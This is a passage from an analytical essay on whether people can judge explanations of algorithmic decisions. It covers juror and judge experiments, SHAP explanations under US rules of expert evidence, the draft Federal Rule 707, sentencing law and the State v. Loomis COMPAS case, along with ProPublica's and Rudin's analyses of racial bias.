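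Eight judges are too few to show how common this reaction is. They had an accurate explanation that might have given them reason to doubt a recommendation, and their mistake was failing to use it that way, rather than trusting too much.

Most experiments with jurors concern forensic science, where the comparable question is whether jurors give less weight to an untested method. *Science, Technology, or the Expert Witness* (2016) tested this question in an online experiment and in a realistic simulation with real jurors or people eligible to serve. In both, the examiner's background and experience strongly affected how jurors rated the evidence. Scientific testing of the method had an inconsistent effect online and none in the simulation. In an experiment by Schweitzer that the National Institute of Justice describes, the examiner's experience also appeared to influence mock jurors more than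 the method's validation did, although it did not seem to change their verdicts.

*The Message or the Messenger* (Gittings, Giffin and Salerno, 2025) reports three studies in which 1,853 mock jurors read an expert's testimony about traces of DNA left by touch. How satisfying jurors found the explanation was the only consistent predictor of how expert the witness seemed to them, and jurors who thought the witness more expert were more likely to reach the verdict the testimony supported. The witness's education, sex and direct contact with the evidence had no consistent effect on verdicts. Earlier studies may have found a larger effect of the witness's background because they varied several credentials at once.

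Satisfaction is close to plausibility. Gittings and colleagues chose to measure it partly because people know whether an explanation satisfies them even when they can't judge whether it is correct. This makes satisfaction useful in an experiment, but it is worrying for a court that relies on jurors to discount a fluent but false account. Some of the link between satisfaction and belief in the witness may exist because jurors who already believed the witness rated the explanation more highly.

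There is less evidence about algorithms in particular. In *Demonstrative Evidence and the Use of Algorithms in Jury Trials*, Rogers and Vanderplas (2023) gave 569 mock jurors a transcript about a bullet found at a robbery. In some versions, an algorithm had also compared the bullets, and one of its developers explained how it worked and what its limits were. Jurors rated the evidence as highly reliable in every version, with nearly all ratings at the top of the scale, so the experiment could hardly detect any effect of the algorithm. The researchers conclude that future transcripts should give jurors more reason to doubt the evidence.

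They also describe an earlier experiment in which software compared fingerprints and reported that their similarity was between 10 and 100,000 times more likely if they came from the same person. Jurors' estimates of the chance that the defendant had left the prints did not differ significantly across that range. People may likewise respond little to a stated error rate for an explanation.

### Explanations that let people check the answer

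Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that an explanation helps someone make a decision only to the extent that it lets them check whether the model's answer is right. Their theory fits many of these results.

Their main example is a maze. If a model only classifies the maze as solvable, a person who doubts the answer has to solve the maze to check it. If the model also draws a route, the person can see in seconds whether it crosses a wall. The person can then accept the valid routes and work only on the mazes where the model failed, so the two together can do better than either alone, even if the model is less accurate than the person. The check can only confirm that a maze is solvable, because a route that crosses a wall doesn't prove that no other route exists.

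A list of important inputs doesn't let people check whether the model's answer is right. Knowing that a model relied on the word "engaging" doesn't settle whether a film review is favourable overall. A list sometimes exposes an obvious fault, such as a cancer diagnosis based on a mark outside the lung, but Fok and Weld think this happens too rarely to help much, because models often make mistakes for reasons that look sensible. A model can also be right for a bad reason, and a person who spots that reason may reject a correct answer.

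Fok and Weld list 29 decision tasks from published experiments. In five, people with explanations clearly did better than both people alone and the model alone, and in all five the explanation let them check the model's answer. In 21 others, the explanation allowed no check, and people with explanations did not beat both. The remaining three were ambiguous because showing the model's answer and confidence without an explanation also worked. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld judged for themselves which explanations allowed a check, and the studies' results were already known. It needs confirmation from experiments that classify the explanations in advance.

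They also claim that for a single, isolated decision, faithfulness matters less than being able to check the answer. Suppose a model flags a payslip as forged and explains that the employer closed two years before the payslip's date. A loan officer can look the employer up. If it had closed by then, the payslip is suspect, whether or not the model used that fact.

This argument is persuasive when the only aim is to get the answer right, but much less so when someone needs to know why the model picked out a particular applicant. A bank's model might flag people with foreign-sounding names, and a second program might then search their applications for problems to give as the explanation. Every explanation could be true and easy to check, and the selection would still be discriminatory. Fok and Weld limit their claim to individual decisions and accept that explanations serve other purposes,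 including audits and legal compliance.

The theory also offers little help when nobody can check the answer in time. If a judge reads that a defendant is likely to be rearrested because he has missed two court dates, the judge can confirm the missed dates but can't confirm at the hearing that he will be rearrested. As with a single loan, the later outcome won't show whether the forecast was sound. Fok and Weld acknowledge that this kind of uncertainty limits how useful any check can be. Their list includes Green and Chen's experiments on pretrial detention and lending, and explanations didn't help people outperform the model in either.

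Fok and Weld's advice to defer to a model if it is likely to do better than the person deciding still applies to such forecasts. Validating the model's outputs can establish whether it is likely to do better, but not whether its stated reason is faithful. The experiments with data scientists suggest that the judge probably couldn't tell by reading the reason.

### From vignettes to real courts and clinics

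In vignette studies, unlike in real cases, researchers know the right answer, give everyone the same facts, and choose at random who sees an explanation. Any difference between the groups is therefore probably due to the explanation. This makes Jabbour and colleagues' result good evidence that saliency maps did not reliably protect clinicians from a biased model under those conditions.

The experiment is poor evidence of how often this happens in hospitals. Half of the AI cases came from models built to be systematically wrong, presumably far more than a clinician would meet at work. A hospital doctor can also examine the patient again, order another test or ask a real colleague. Jury experiments also leave out much of a real trial. Rogers and Vanderplas point out that their participants read a transcript, heard none of the other evidence a trial might include and did not deliberate. But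 more realism won't necessarily make jurors look better. In the 2016 experiments, participants paid limited attention to scientific testing when the study was online and none in the realistic simulation.

Real judges also know things that a vignette omits. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) examined a sample of bail decisions in Harris County, Texas, that the recorded data could not explain. All of them involved errors in the records, charges from elsewhere or details of the case that the judge had mentioned but the data lacked. Such knowledge could help a judge notice that a risk score rests on a mistake, which participants in a vignette experiment have no chance to do.

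Field evidence suggests that judges are less easily swayed by risk scores than the laboratory results might imply. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, review the research on these scores in criminal courts, including the first randomized trial with real judges, which covered 1,891 cases. Judges who received the Public Safety Assessment followed its recommendation about 70 per cent of the time, and their error rates about reoffending did not differ significantly from those of judges who did not receive it. The review finds no sign that judges rely too heavily on such scores, and reports that the influence of one tool in Virginia declined over time.

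That trial tested a score, not an explanation of the score, and very few trials like it exist. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) found no other with its full results publicly available, and used the trial's data to show that the design of a trial can change the effect it measures.

Judges who often disagree with a score do not necessarily disagree in the right cases. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a study by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang of 62 judges, in which some judges who overrode the algorithm's recommendations did better than the algorithm and others did worse. The better judges were less likely to release defendants whose cases had aggravating circumstances, while the worse ones were more likely to jail people with an address in another state, which does little to predict misconduct before trial.

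## Would a trial court admit an explanation that has not been validated?

At a trial, the judge can keep a doubtful explanation from the jury. This protection matters because people who receive explanations are poor at spotting unsound ones. US courts apply one of two main tests to expert evidence, and under either, a careful judge should usually exclude an unvalidated explanation offered as proof of why a model reached its output. Some judges would probably admit it anyway and leave the other side to attack it. Because the tests are for expert evidence, they also leave a gap when a party offers an AI system's output without an expert.

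### Frye, Daubert and Rule 702

The older test comes from *Frye v. United States* (1923), in which a federal appeals court rejected an early lie detector based on blood pressure because the technique had not gained general acceptance among specialists in its field. Several states, including New York and Washington, still use this test.

Federal courts and most states instead follow *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), in which the Supreme Court told judges to assess for themselves whether an expert's method is reliable. The Court suggested several factors to consider, none of them decisive by itself: whether anyone has tested the method, whether it has undergone peer review, how often it gives wrong results, whether standards govern its use, and whether specialists generally accept it.

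Federal Rule of Evidence 702 sets the conditions for admitting expert testimony. The expert's knowledge must help the jury, and the testimony must rest on sufficient facts or data and on reliable principles and methods, reliably applied to the case. Since December 2023, the rule has stated that the party offering the expert must show the judge that all these conditions are more likely than not met. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) explains that many courts and litigants had been treating them as questions of weight for the jury.

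A judge who doubts that an explanation method works can therefore no longer admit it just because the other side can cross-examine the expert. If the arguments for and against its reliability are equally strong, the judge must exclude it. To admit it, the judge must find that the expert reached their conclusion reliably, but doesn't have to agree with that conclusion.

### A SHAP explanation, factor by factor

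Suppose a woman sues a bank that refused her a loan, claiming that its model used her postcode as a stand-in for ethnicity. The bank calls a data scientist who has run SHAP on her application. SHAP attributed the largest share of her risk score to her debt and a small share to her postcode. The data scientist wants to tell the jury that the model refused her because of her debt and not her postcode, but hasn't rerun the model on altered versions of her application to test this.

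The bank has probably tested the model's predictions, but not the expert's claim about debt. A judge might reasonably ask why an expert with access to the model didn't change the debt, then the postcode, and see whether the loan was still refused. The expert could point to published tests of SHAP instead. The freight study supports SHAP's choice of important inputs, but Bilodeau and colleagues' experiments count against using SHAP to predict the effect of a small change.

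Peer review only partly helps the expert, because researchers have reviewed and published both SHAP's formula and its failures. A published proof that the shares add up correctly doesn't establish whether the largest share identifies the reason for a refusal. The lending model itself may never have had outside review, although good results on new borrowers could make up for that.

The bank is most likely to confuse the accuracy of its model with the accuracy of the explanations when it reports an error rate. It might report that its predicted default rates were within one percentage point of the actual rates, but that figure does not measure how often SHAP explanations are wrong. The expert could calculate an error rate for a specific claim about the reasons, for instance by taking 500 refused applications and counting how often removing the input with the largest share reversed the refusal.

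There are also few standards for these explanations. Banks in many countries have established procedures for validating credit models, but no official standard specifies which reference cases SHAP should use or what minimum score its explanations must reach. If the bank's expert compared the applicant only with people from her own postcode, SHAP would attribute none of the decision to the postcode, however much the model relied on it. The expert would then mislead the jury despite having followed the SHAP procedure correctly.

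In a *Frye* court, which admits methods that specialists generally accept, the result could depend on how broadly the judge defines the method. SHAP in general might pass, because data scientists use it widely and few would object to using it to look for faults in a model. Far fewer would agree that an untested SHAP chart proves why one person was refused, so that use should not pass. The practitioners whom Krishna and colleagues interviewed had no agreed way to settle conflicts between explanation methods.

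Finally, the judge has to consider whether the numbers support the opinion. In *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997), the Supreme Court held that a judge may exclude an opinion when the gap between the data and the conclusion is too great. Here the data show how SHAP divided the difference between the applicant's score and an average, while the conclusion is that her postcode made no difference to the refusal. The gap is especially wide if people in her postcode tend to have more debt, because the two inputs are then correlated.

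The judge could let the expert present the shares and the reference cases but forbid any statement about the reason for the refusal. That would respect the limits of the method, but jurors might still infer a reason from the chart. Excluding the chart under Rule 403, which covers misleading evidence, seems better unless the chart serves another purpose.

The applicant's expert would face the same test when using a SHAP chart to argue that the bank's model counted her postcode against her. That is fair in principle, but the applicant may have no way to rerun the model, so strict rules could exclude her explanation more often than the bank's.

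### What courts have done with DNA software

The best-known US rulings on complex software concern its outputs, not explanations of how it produced them. Probabilistic genotyping programs, for example, interpret DNA mixtures from several people. They report a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the DNA results would be if the suspect had contributed to the mixture than if a stranger had contributed instead.

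In *United States v. Gissantaner* (2021), a federal appeals court reversed a trial judge's decision to exclude DNA evidence from a gun. The gun had DNA from three people on it. A program called STRmix estimated that the suspect had contributed about 7 per cent and calculated a likelihood ratio of 49 million. The appeals court applied the *Daubert* factors, relying on dozens of peer-reviewed articles, the program's wide use by crime laboratories, and a study in which the program correctly excluded about 99 per cent of people known not to have contributed.

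New York's highest court reached a similar result under *Frye* for a rival program, TrueAllele, in *People v. Wakefield* (2022). It upheld the admission of TrueAllele's results even though the program's maker kept the source code secret. Judge Jenny Rivera wrote separately that the trial court should not have admitted the results without more independent validation.

In *People v. Hillary* (2016), however, a New York trial judge excluded a STRmix result because the police laboratory had not validated the program for its own use. TrueAllele had produced a different result for the same sample. The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology warned in 2016 that published studies supported these programs only for certain mixtures. With three contributors, the smallest share had to be at least 20 per cent of the DNA. The smallest share in *Gissantaner* was 7 per cent, although later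 studies covered shares below 20 per cent.

Courts admitted these programs largely because laboratories can test them on DNA mixtures from known people. Nobody can check directly that 49 million was the right number for that gun, but studies can show how often the software gives large numbers for people whose DNA isn't in the mixture. A planted-answer test could provide similar evidence about SHAP. The expert would count how often SHAP distinguished lending models built to rely on postcode from models built not to. This would give the judge an error rate for explanations of similar models.

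### *Washington v. Puloka*

The defendant in *Washington v. Puloka* (2024) faced murder charges after a shooting outside a bar. His lawyers wanted to show the jury a bystander's phone video that an expert had sharpened with commercial AI software. A forensic video analyst for the prosecution testified that the software had added and altered detail. The enhanced version had sixteen times as many pixels as the original, and the software generated the extra ones from patterns it had learned.

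The judge excluded the enhanced video under *Frye*. Filmmakers used such software, but forensic video analysts had not accepted it for determining what a camera had recorded. The judge also objected that the program's methods were opaque, and that arguing about them would confuse the jury and lead to a trial within the trial.

The ruling is from one trial court and doesn't bind others. Its reasoning about acceptance still applies well to explanations, because a sharpened video and a SHAP chart can both be useful in one profession without being reliable evidence in another. Unlike a developer who uses SHAP to look for bugs, a juror can't test the suspicions the chart raises.

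### When no expert testifies

Rule 702 applies to witnesses, so if an expert relies on an AI system, the judge can examine the system along with the expert's opinion. But a party might offer the output through someone who only operated the software, or with no witness at all. The committee gives the example of facial recognition evidence from a person who "pressed the button" and has no idea how the system works.

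Other rules don't fill this gap. Under Rule 902(13), a certificate can establish that a printout came from a particular system, but not that its contents are accurate. A loan officer could produce an authentic printout that reads "principal reason: high debt" without knowing anything about the software that generated those words.

The committee responded by proposing a new Rule 707. It voted 8–1 in May 2025 to seek public comment, according to *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, by the law firm Proskauer. In its report, the committee gave the example of an AI diagnosis offered in a malpractice case to show that a doctor had missed something. The Justice Department cast the only vote against publication in the committee and, according to Bloomberg Government's *Judiciary to Get Public Feedback on Draft AI Evidence Rule* (2025), did so again in the committee that supervises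 it.

Under the draft version published in August 2025, "machine-generated evidence" offered without an expert had to meet Rule 702's conditions if that rule would have applied to a witness saying the same thing. The draft exempted simple scientific instruments.

By the February 2026 deadline, the committee had received 59 written comments. Three supported the rule as it stood, 27 supported it with changes, and 27 opposed it. Most commenters thought the term "machine-generated" was too broad, and several wanted the rule to require advance notice. They disagreed about whether a court should ever admit AI output without an expert to vouch for it.

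The committee's reporter, who drafts its proposals, prepared three revised versions. One required an expert to establish that the output was reliable, and another also required an expert at the trial itself. Members preferred a third version, which has these main features:

- The party offering the output must ordinarily provide an expert to explain how the system reliably produced it.
- In exceptional circumstances, the judge may rely on other proof of reliability.
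- The other side must get reasonable notice and a fair opportunity to respond.
- The rule covers "artificial intelligence" instead of anything machine-generated, and it excludes facts that a court can accept without proof, such as distances on Google Maps.

This redraft may not cover explanations. It defines AI as a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives people have set. A lending model fits that definition, but SHAP arguably doesn't, because it divides up a prediction another system has made. A bank could therefore argue that the rule covers its model's score but not its SHAP chart. A human witness would need expertise to make the kind of claim shown in the chart, so the committee would do well to cover such explanations expressly.

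### Is the real test explanation or validation?

Under the draft note that accompanies the rule, if nobody can explain how a system works, a judge should usually find that the party offering its output has not shown the method to be reliable. The party can still overcome this by having an expert describe how developers trained the system and prove, for example through validation studies, that it has a low error rate.

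Validation can therefore make an unexplained output admissible. The draft always requires the party to show that the method leads to reliable conclusions, so nothing in it lets an explanation make up for an output that is often wrong. The test for outputs is thus validation, which an explanation can help a court apply, for instance by revealing that the training data included nobody like the defendant.

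Most of the other checks in the note also concern validation. Judges would ask whether the training data represent the relevant population, whether anyone has validated the system in similar circumstances, and whether the output can be reproduced. They would also ask whether independent evaluators have tested the system and whether the opponent has access to it. The only check that directly concerns explanation is whether the opponent has enough information about how and why the process works.

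This seems the right order of priority when the party wants to prove the output itself. If a hospital offers a scan classifier's diagnosis, a low error rate on similar patients is better evidence than a persuasive heat map. The DNA cases took much the same approach.

An unvalidated explanation is in a weaker position, and how much weaker depends on why a party offers it. If a party offers a SHAP chart only to persuade the judge that the output is reliable, the judge may consider it even if the jury could never see it, because Rule 104(a) frees judges from most evidence rules when they decide admissibility. But the chart shouldn't count for much. The requirement that an expert "explain how the system ... reliably produced the evidence" would achieve little if the expert could satisfy it with a fluent account that might not reflect how the system works.

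In the discrimination case, the bank wants to prove the explanation itself. A low error rate for default predictions can't make up for the lack of validation, because the dispute is about why the model refused the applicant. The bank needs an error rate for its explanations, or a direct test on her file. The transparency of SHAP's formula would not help, because the shares it calculates may still fail to support the claim about her debt.

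The draft note also recommends that judges consider warning jurors that machine-generated evidence can be wrong. Jurors should hear such a warning, but the experiments on how people use explanations give little reason to rely on the warning.

### Objections to Rule 707

The American Bar Association calls the proposed rule redundant, according to LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026). Elizabeth Shapiro, the Justice Department's representative on the committee, also argued that judges can already demand an expert under Rule 611, which lets them control how parties present evidence. Andrea Roth, a Berkeley law professor who has worked on the proposal from the beginning, replied that a judge could currently admit a program's analytical conclusions through an ordinary witness without any scrutiny under Rule 702. She considered that untenable. The two positions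 are compatible, because a judge may have the power to demand an expert and not use it, but Roth's argument is stronger for a defendant whose judge doesn't use that power.

Others called the rule premature. One witness told the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) that a search of case law up to January 2026 had found no attempt to offer a generative AI system's conclusions without an expert. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association replied that parties were already presenting AI evidence without an expert, especially in criminal cases, and Nicole Owens, the federal public defender for Idaho, also reported seeing it. Published opinions are a poor guide to how common the practice is because many disputes over evidence never produce one, particularly when a defendant pleads guilty.

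The objection that the rule was too broad led to changes. Owens and Roth distinguished between software that copies the contents of a phone and software that analyses them to infer, for example, who someone's key contacts are. Only the second needs the scrutiny that experts get. The same distinction would work for explanations. A log of the inputs that a lending model received is a copy, while a statement about which inputs led to the refusal is an inference. The Justice Department still objected that many common forensic tools mix AI with other technology, and that the new definition might cover them.

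The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Counsels Rejection of Proposed New Federal Evidentiary Rule for AI* (2026) made nearly the opposite complaint, that the published text would encourage parties to offer unreliable evidence. If a rule sets conditions for admitting AI output without an expert, parties might conclude that they don't normally need one. The redraft partly addresses this by ordinarily requiring an expert. The American College of Trial Lawyers' *Presentation with Hank D. Fellows Jr. on Proposed FRE 707* endorsed the rule because AI outputs often work like expert testimony and should meet the same standard.

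Expert fees are a serious worry for people with little money. A tenant who wanted to use an AI analysis of her landlord's accounts might have to pay an expert more than the claim was worth. Roth read the redraft as allowing an expert to submit a written statement instead of testifying, which would cost less. She also asked for a good-cause exception to the notice requirement, because defendants may not know before trial that they will need an expert. Without any rule, a poor defendant may have to hire an expert to show that the prosecution's software is unreliable. Rule 707 would put that cost on the party that chose to use the software, which in criminal cases is usually the state.

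### What came of the October 2026 meeting

In May 2026 the committee decided to consult technical experts and practising lawyers before holding a second round of public comment. It wanted help defining AI and working out how parties could show that AI output is reliable. It also planned to discuss a separate draft rule on deepfakes, which are realistic fabrications.

The committee met in Boston on 15 October. *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription*, by the consultant Brinsa (2026), describes an opening panel on deepfakes, where a lawyer from OpenAI doubted that any scientific method would be able to detect AI images in the future. That doubt is relevant to whether a recording is genuine, but it doesn't help a judge decide whether a genuine explanation is faithful.

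The meeting did not settle Rule 707's future. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the wider project, amid concerns about burdens on litigators, the slow pace of rulemaking and the definition of AI. Before the meeting, Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that no version could take effect for more than three years. Rule 707 remains a draft with no legal force, so judges who want to close the gap have to use the existing rules.

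### Bellin's alternative: treat AI statements as hearsay

The evidence scholar Jeffrey Bellin has instead proposed treating the statements of AI systems as hearsay. Hearsay is a statement made outside the courtroom that a party offers to prove what it asserts. Courts exclude it unless an exception applies, mainly because the other side can't cross-examine whoever made it. The federal rules require the speaker to be a person, so they don't currently treat a machine's output as hearsay.

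The committee thinks the hearsay rule is a poor fit because its usual remedy is to bring the speaker into court for cross-examination, and nobody can cross-examine an AI process. Under Bellin's approach, that same fact is a reason to keep the system's statements from the jury unless there is some other reason to trust them.

A judge could exclude a language model's stated reasons without first deciding how to measure their faithfulness. If a bank offered the model's sentence "I refused this application because of high debt", it would be offering an assertion by something that can't testify about it. An expert might still use the sentence as one basis for an opinion. Rule 703 lets experts rely on hearsay if others in their field reasonably would, but it strictly limits how much of it they can disclose to the jury.

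Applying the existing hearsay exceptions to AI could produce odd results. A party's own statements are admissible against it, so the applicant might be able to use the bank's computer-generated reason against the bank, but this exception would not let the bank use it in its own favour. The bank might instead argue that the printout was a business record, which is another exception, and the applicant would then have to show that it was untrustworthy. That would put the burden on the person with the least access to the model, whereas Rule 702 puts it on the party offering the evidence.

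Identifying a statement is also harder when the output is a number or a heat map. The defendant in *Wakefield* argued that he had a right to confront the DNA software. In 2019 an intermediate appeals court held that the real speaker was the software's developer, who had testified, but it left open whether an AI system could be the speaker in a future case.

A hearsay rule would be a useful default against unexplained assertions made without a witness. It is less suited to judging an expert's method, because a witness who can be cross-examined may still rely on an explanation technique that doesn't work. Courts would still need Rule 702 to judge the method.

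### Canada and Germany

Canadian judges also screen expert evidence before a jury hears it. Under *R. v. Mohan* (1994), the evidence must be relevant, necessary and given by a qualified expert. In *R. v. J.-L.J.* (2000), the Supreme Court of Canada drew on the *Daubert* factors to assess novel science and upheld the exclusion of a psychiatrist's opinion that rested partly on a test of physical arousal. Therapists found the test useful, but nobody had shown that it was reliable enough to help decide whether someone had committed a crime. A Canadian judge could similarly find that a SHAP chart helps a developer debug a model but that nobody has shown it is reliable enough to use as evidence.

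Ontario may soon have rules on AI-generated evidence in civil cases. Wilbur (2026), in *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence*, reported on 3 November that the province's Civil Rules Committee had draft rules on such evidence and on deepfakes, and expected to release the text that month. How useful the rules are for assessing explanations will depend on whether they require proof that the stated reasons are faithful as well as proof that the output is accurate.

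Germany, a civil-law country, relies less on excluding evidence. Judges there evaluate evidence freely and must give reasons for their conclusions, which a higher court can review. In civil cases the court normally appoints the expert, and a report the bank commissioned would count as part of the bank's argument. This gives the bank less freedom to choose a convenient explanation method, though a court-appointed expert could still choose a bad one.

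German courts can nevertheless be strict about method. In a 1999 decision on psychological assessments of witnesses, the Federal Court of Justice required experts to assume that a witness's statement is untrue until the facts they have gathered are no longer compatible with that assumption. Under the same method, an expert in the loan case would assume that debt did not cause the refusal, then rerun the model to test that assumption.

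## What standard applies at sentencing?

Most of the rules that could keep an untested explanation out of a trial don't apply at sentencing. Rule 1101(d) of the Federal Rules of Evidence (*Article XI. Miscellaneous Rules*) exempts sentencing, along with decisions on bail and probation, from every rule except those on privilege. A federal judge can therefore read a risk score, or somebody's account of what produced it, without first deciding whether the method satisfies Rule 702.

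### The federal test of reliability

The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit (2013) explained that, instead of those rules, judges use a test from the federal sentencing guidelines, found in a policy statement in the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Guidelines Manual* (2025). When the parties reasonably dispute a fact that matters to the sentence, the judge may consider information that would be inadmissible at trial, provided it has "sufficient indicia of reliability to support its probable accuracy". The defendant normally gets the presentence report, a probation officer's account of him and his offence, at least 35 days before the hearing, and has 14 days to object to it. The judge can often settle a dispute on written statements, but according to the commentary, a hearing with evidence is sometimes the only reliable way to do so.

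The test is looser than Rule 702, but a judge's sentencing decision can still fail it. In *United States v. Miele*, a 1993 case, the length of the sentence depended on the quantity of drugs, and most of the evidence for that quantity came from an addicted informant with a poor memory. The trial judge made only a bare finding about the amount, and the appeals court vacated the sentence.

The commentary also allows statements from an informant whom the government won't name, if there is good cause for the secrecy and other evidence sufficiently corroborates the statements. A secret model is in a similar position, though the commentary doesn't mention algorithms. By analogy, a judge would ask why the defence can't see the model and what other evidence supports its output.

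The judge would also have to decide whether a risk rating, the explanation for it, or both need to be accurate. Suppose a presentence report says that a tool rates the defendant high risk because he has failed on parole. A study of the tool's predictions could support the rating, but it couldn't show that his parole record was the reason for it. A judge who has only that study should therefore ignore the stated reason, which might otherwise persuade her that he can't cope with supervision.

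### *State v. Loomis*

Each state has its own sentencing law, within the limits of the US Constitution. The best-known ruling on a secret risk score is the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). Prosecutors had charged Loomis with five offences related to a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part in the shooting but pleaded guilty to two of the less serious charges, attempting to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent.

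Loomis's presentence report included a COMPAS assessment. It showed three bars, each on a scale of one to ten, for the risk of reoffending before trial, of reoffending generally and of violence. He scored high on all three. The report included a warning against using the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe a sentence should be. The prosecutor urged the judge to use them anyway. The judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history under supervision and the risk assessment, and imposed six years in prison and five years of supervision.

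Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, treated the calculation as a trade secret. Loomis could see his scores and a list of 21 questions with the answers on file, one of which recorded 12 arrests. Neither he nor the judge could see how much each answer counted. David Thompson, a defence expert, later testified that the judge didn't know whether the software had compared Loomis with people from Wisconsin, New York or California.

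Loomis argued that this violated his due process right to a sentence based on accurate information. He relied on *Gardner v. Florida* (1977), in which a judge had imposed a death sentence partly because of information that the lawyers never saw. The Wisconsin Supreme Court replied that Loomis had seen the same assessment as the judge, could check the answers, and could argue that the scores were wrong. Loomis also argued that COMPAS would fail the *Daubert* test. The court declined to consider that argument because the rules of evidence don't apply at sentencing.

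Checking the answers is not enough if nobody knows how the software uses them. *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2018) describes the case of Glenn Rodríguez, who was denied parole after a COMPAS assessment that contained an error. He found the error afterwards but couldn't prove that it had affected his score, so the decision stood.

The Wisconsin court partly filled the gap with unverified explanations. It accepted the statement in Northpointe's guide for practitioners that COMPAS scores depend largely on criminal history. Loomis contended that COMPAS counted gender as a cause of crime, while the state contended that it only compared each offender with others of the same sex. The court did not establish which account was true, but it held that using gender made the scores more accurate. Statistics on reoffending support distinguishing men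 from women in general, but they can't show how COMPAS did so.

### The holding and the warnings

The court held, without dissent, that judges may consider COMPAS scores when diverting low-risk offenders from prison, judging whether someone can live safely under supervision, and setting the conditions of that supervision. They may not use the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be, and a score can't be the deciding factor on supervision. Judges must also give other reasons that independently support the sentence. These rules are hard to reconcile, because a judge who uses a score to decide against diverting a borderline defendant has used it to decide on prison.

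Every presentence report with a COMPAS assessment must now state these limits and should also warn the judge that:

- Northpointe has withheld how the software weighs the factors and calculates the scores.
- The scores rest on group data, so they identify high-risk groups and not a particular high-risk individual.
- Some studies have questioned whether the tool disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk.
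- The tool compares defendants with a national sample, nobody has yet completed a validation study for Wisconsin, and such tools need constant monitoring as populations change.
- Northpointe developed COMPAS for corrections staff and not for sentencing.

The court expected officials to update the warnings as new research appeared. The warnings are honest, but they are of little use to a judge because they give no error rate. A judge who suspects that Loomis's score is too high can't tell from them whether to treat an eight as a seven or as a three.

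Two justices wrote separately. Chief Justice Roggensack stressed that judges may *consider* COMPAS but may not *rely* on it, because reliance would violate due process. Justice Abrahamson would have required judges to discuss the tool's strengths and weaknesses on the record. She also called the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS a significant problem. The justices had repeatedly asked both sides' lawyers how it worked and got few answers. She wrote that the court "needed all the help it could get" and had dissented when it refused Northpointe's offer to file a brief.

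### Can a score be acceptable only if it changes nothing?

The trial judge refused Loomis's request for a new sentencing hearing, explaining that the sentence "would have been exactly the same" without COMPAS. The state supreme court relied on this explanation when it upheld the sentence. Critics object that using a score seems easiest to defend legally when the score has no effect on the sentence.

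*Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2020) develops a version of this objection from a comment by the law professor Brandon Garrett. The Wisconsin court had answered Loomis by pointing out that judges are free to discount a score, but Garrett notes that the judge understands the calculation no better than the defence does. Suppose a defendant has just finished a drug treatment programme that the score doesn't account for. To adjust his score sensibly, the judge needs to know how much his age and record added to it. Otherwise she can only ignore the score, which makes it pointless, or largely accept it and let a secret calculation decide.

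The trial judge described a middle course, in which he used the score only to corroborate what he already thought. But he and the software had both used Loomis's record, so the score was not fully independent evidence. Their agreement may partly have come from counting the same arrests twice, once by each, and nobody could tell how much without knowing the software's weights.

The judge's statement that the score made no difference is also an untested, after-the-fact explanation, but of a human decision. At the sentencing hearing, he had listed the risk assessment among his reasons. He may well have been right that he would have imposed the same sentence without it. But as with the applicant who had two defaults, a reason can contribute to a decision even if the other reasons would have been enough without it.

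The problem is worse if a judge must consider the score. According to the Wisconsin opinion, by 2016 Kentucky's judges had to consider any risk assessment results in the presentence report, and Washington's had to consider risk reports if they were available. Ohio's corrections department had to select a single validated tool. That kind of validation concerns predictions, so a judge couldn't use it to work out how to adjust a score for a fact the tool had missed.

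### ProPublica, Rudin and the effect of race

Two months before the *Loomis* ruling, the news organisation ProPublica published *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, an analysis of COMPAS scores from Broward County, Florida. The analysis describes two kinds of evidence of racial bias, only one of which depends on how the software works.

The first was a count of mistakes among 7,214 defendants. Of those who did not reoffend within two years, 45 per cent of Black defendants had received a medium or high score, compared with 23 per cent of white defendants. Of those who did reoffend, 28 per cent of Black defendants and 48 per cent of white defendants had received a low score.

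ProPublica also fitted a statistical model to find which factors were associated with a higher COMPAS score. It reported that Black defendants were 45 per cent more likely than white defendants to receive a higher score, after allowing for earlier crimes, later reoffending, age and sex. The model is a post hoc explanation of COMPAS, and it can be wrong if it misrepresents how COMPAS uses any of the other inputs.

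Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, argue that Northpointe's guide misrepresented how its software uses age. They plotted defendants' raw scores, which the software later converts to the ten-point scale, against their ages. At each age, people with no criminal history or other risk factors should have the lowest scores, so the bottom edge of the plot should show the contribution of age alone. The guide's formula multiplied age by a fixed weight, which would make this edge a straight line, but the edge was bent. On the violence scale, each extra year lowered the score by about 0.2 points up to age 21, but by less than 0.03 points after 48.

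ProPublica had grouped defendants into three age bands: under 25, 25 to 45, and over 45. Rudin and colleagues estimate that age alone makes an 18-year-old's violence score about 0.9 points higher than a 24-year-old's, yet ProPublica's model treated them as the same age. Black defendants in the data tended to be younger. If they were also younger within each band, the model would have attributed some of the effect of age to race.

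Rudin and colleagues then subtracted their estimate of the age effect and tried to predict the rest of each score. Including the defendant's race hardly improved the predictions. With one method, the typical error for the general score fell only from 0.533 to 0.524. They concluded that COMPAS probably depends on race only weakly, if at all, after accounting for age and criminal history.

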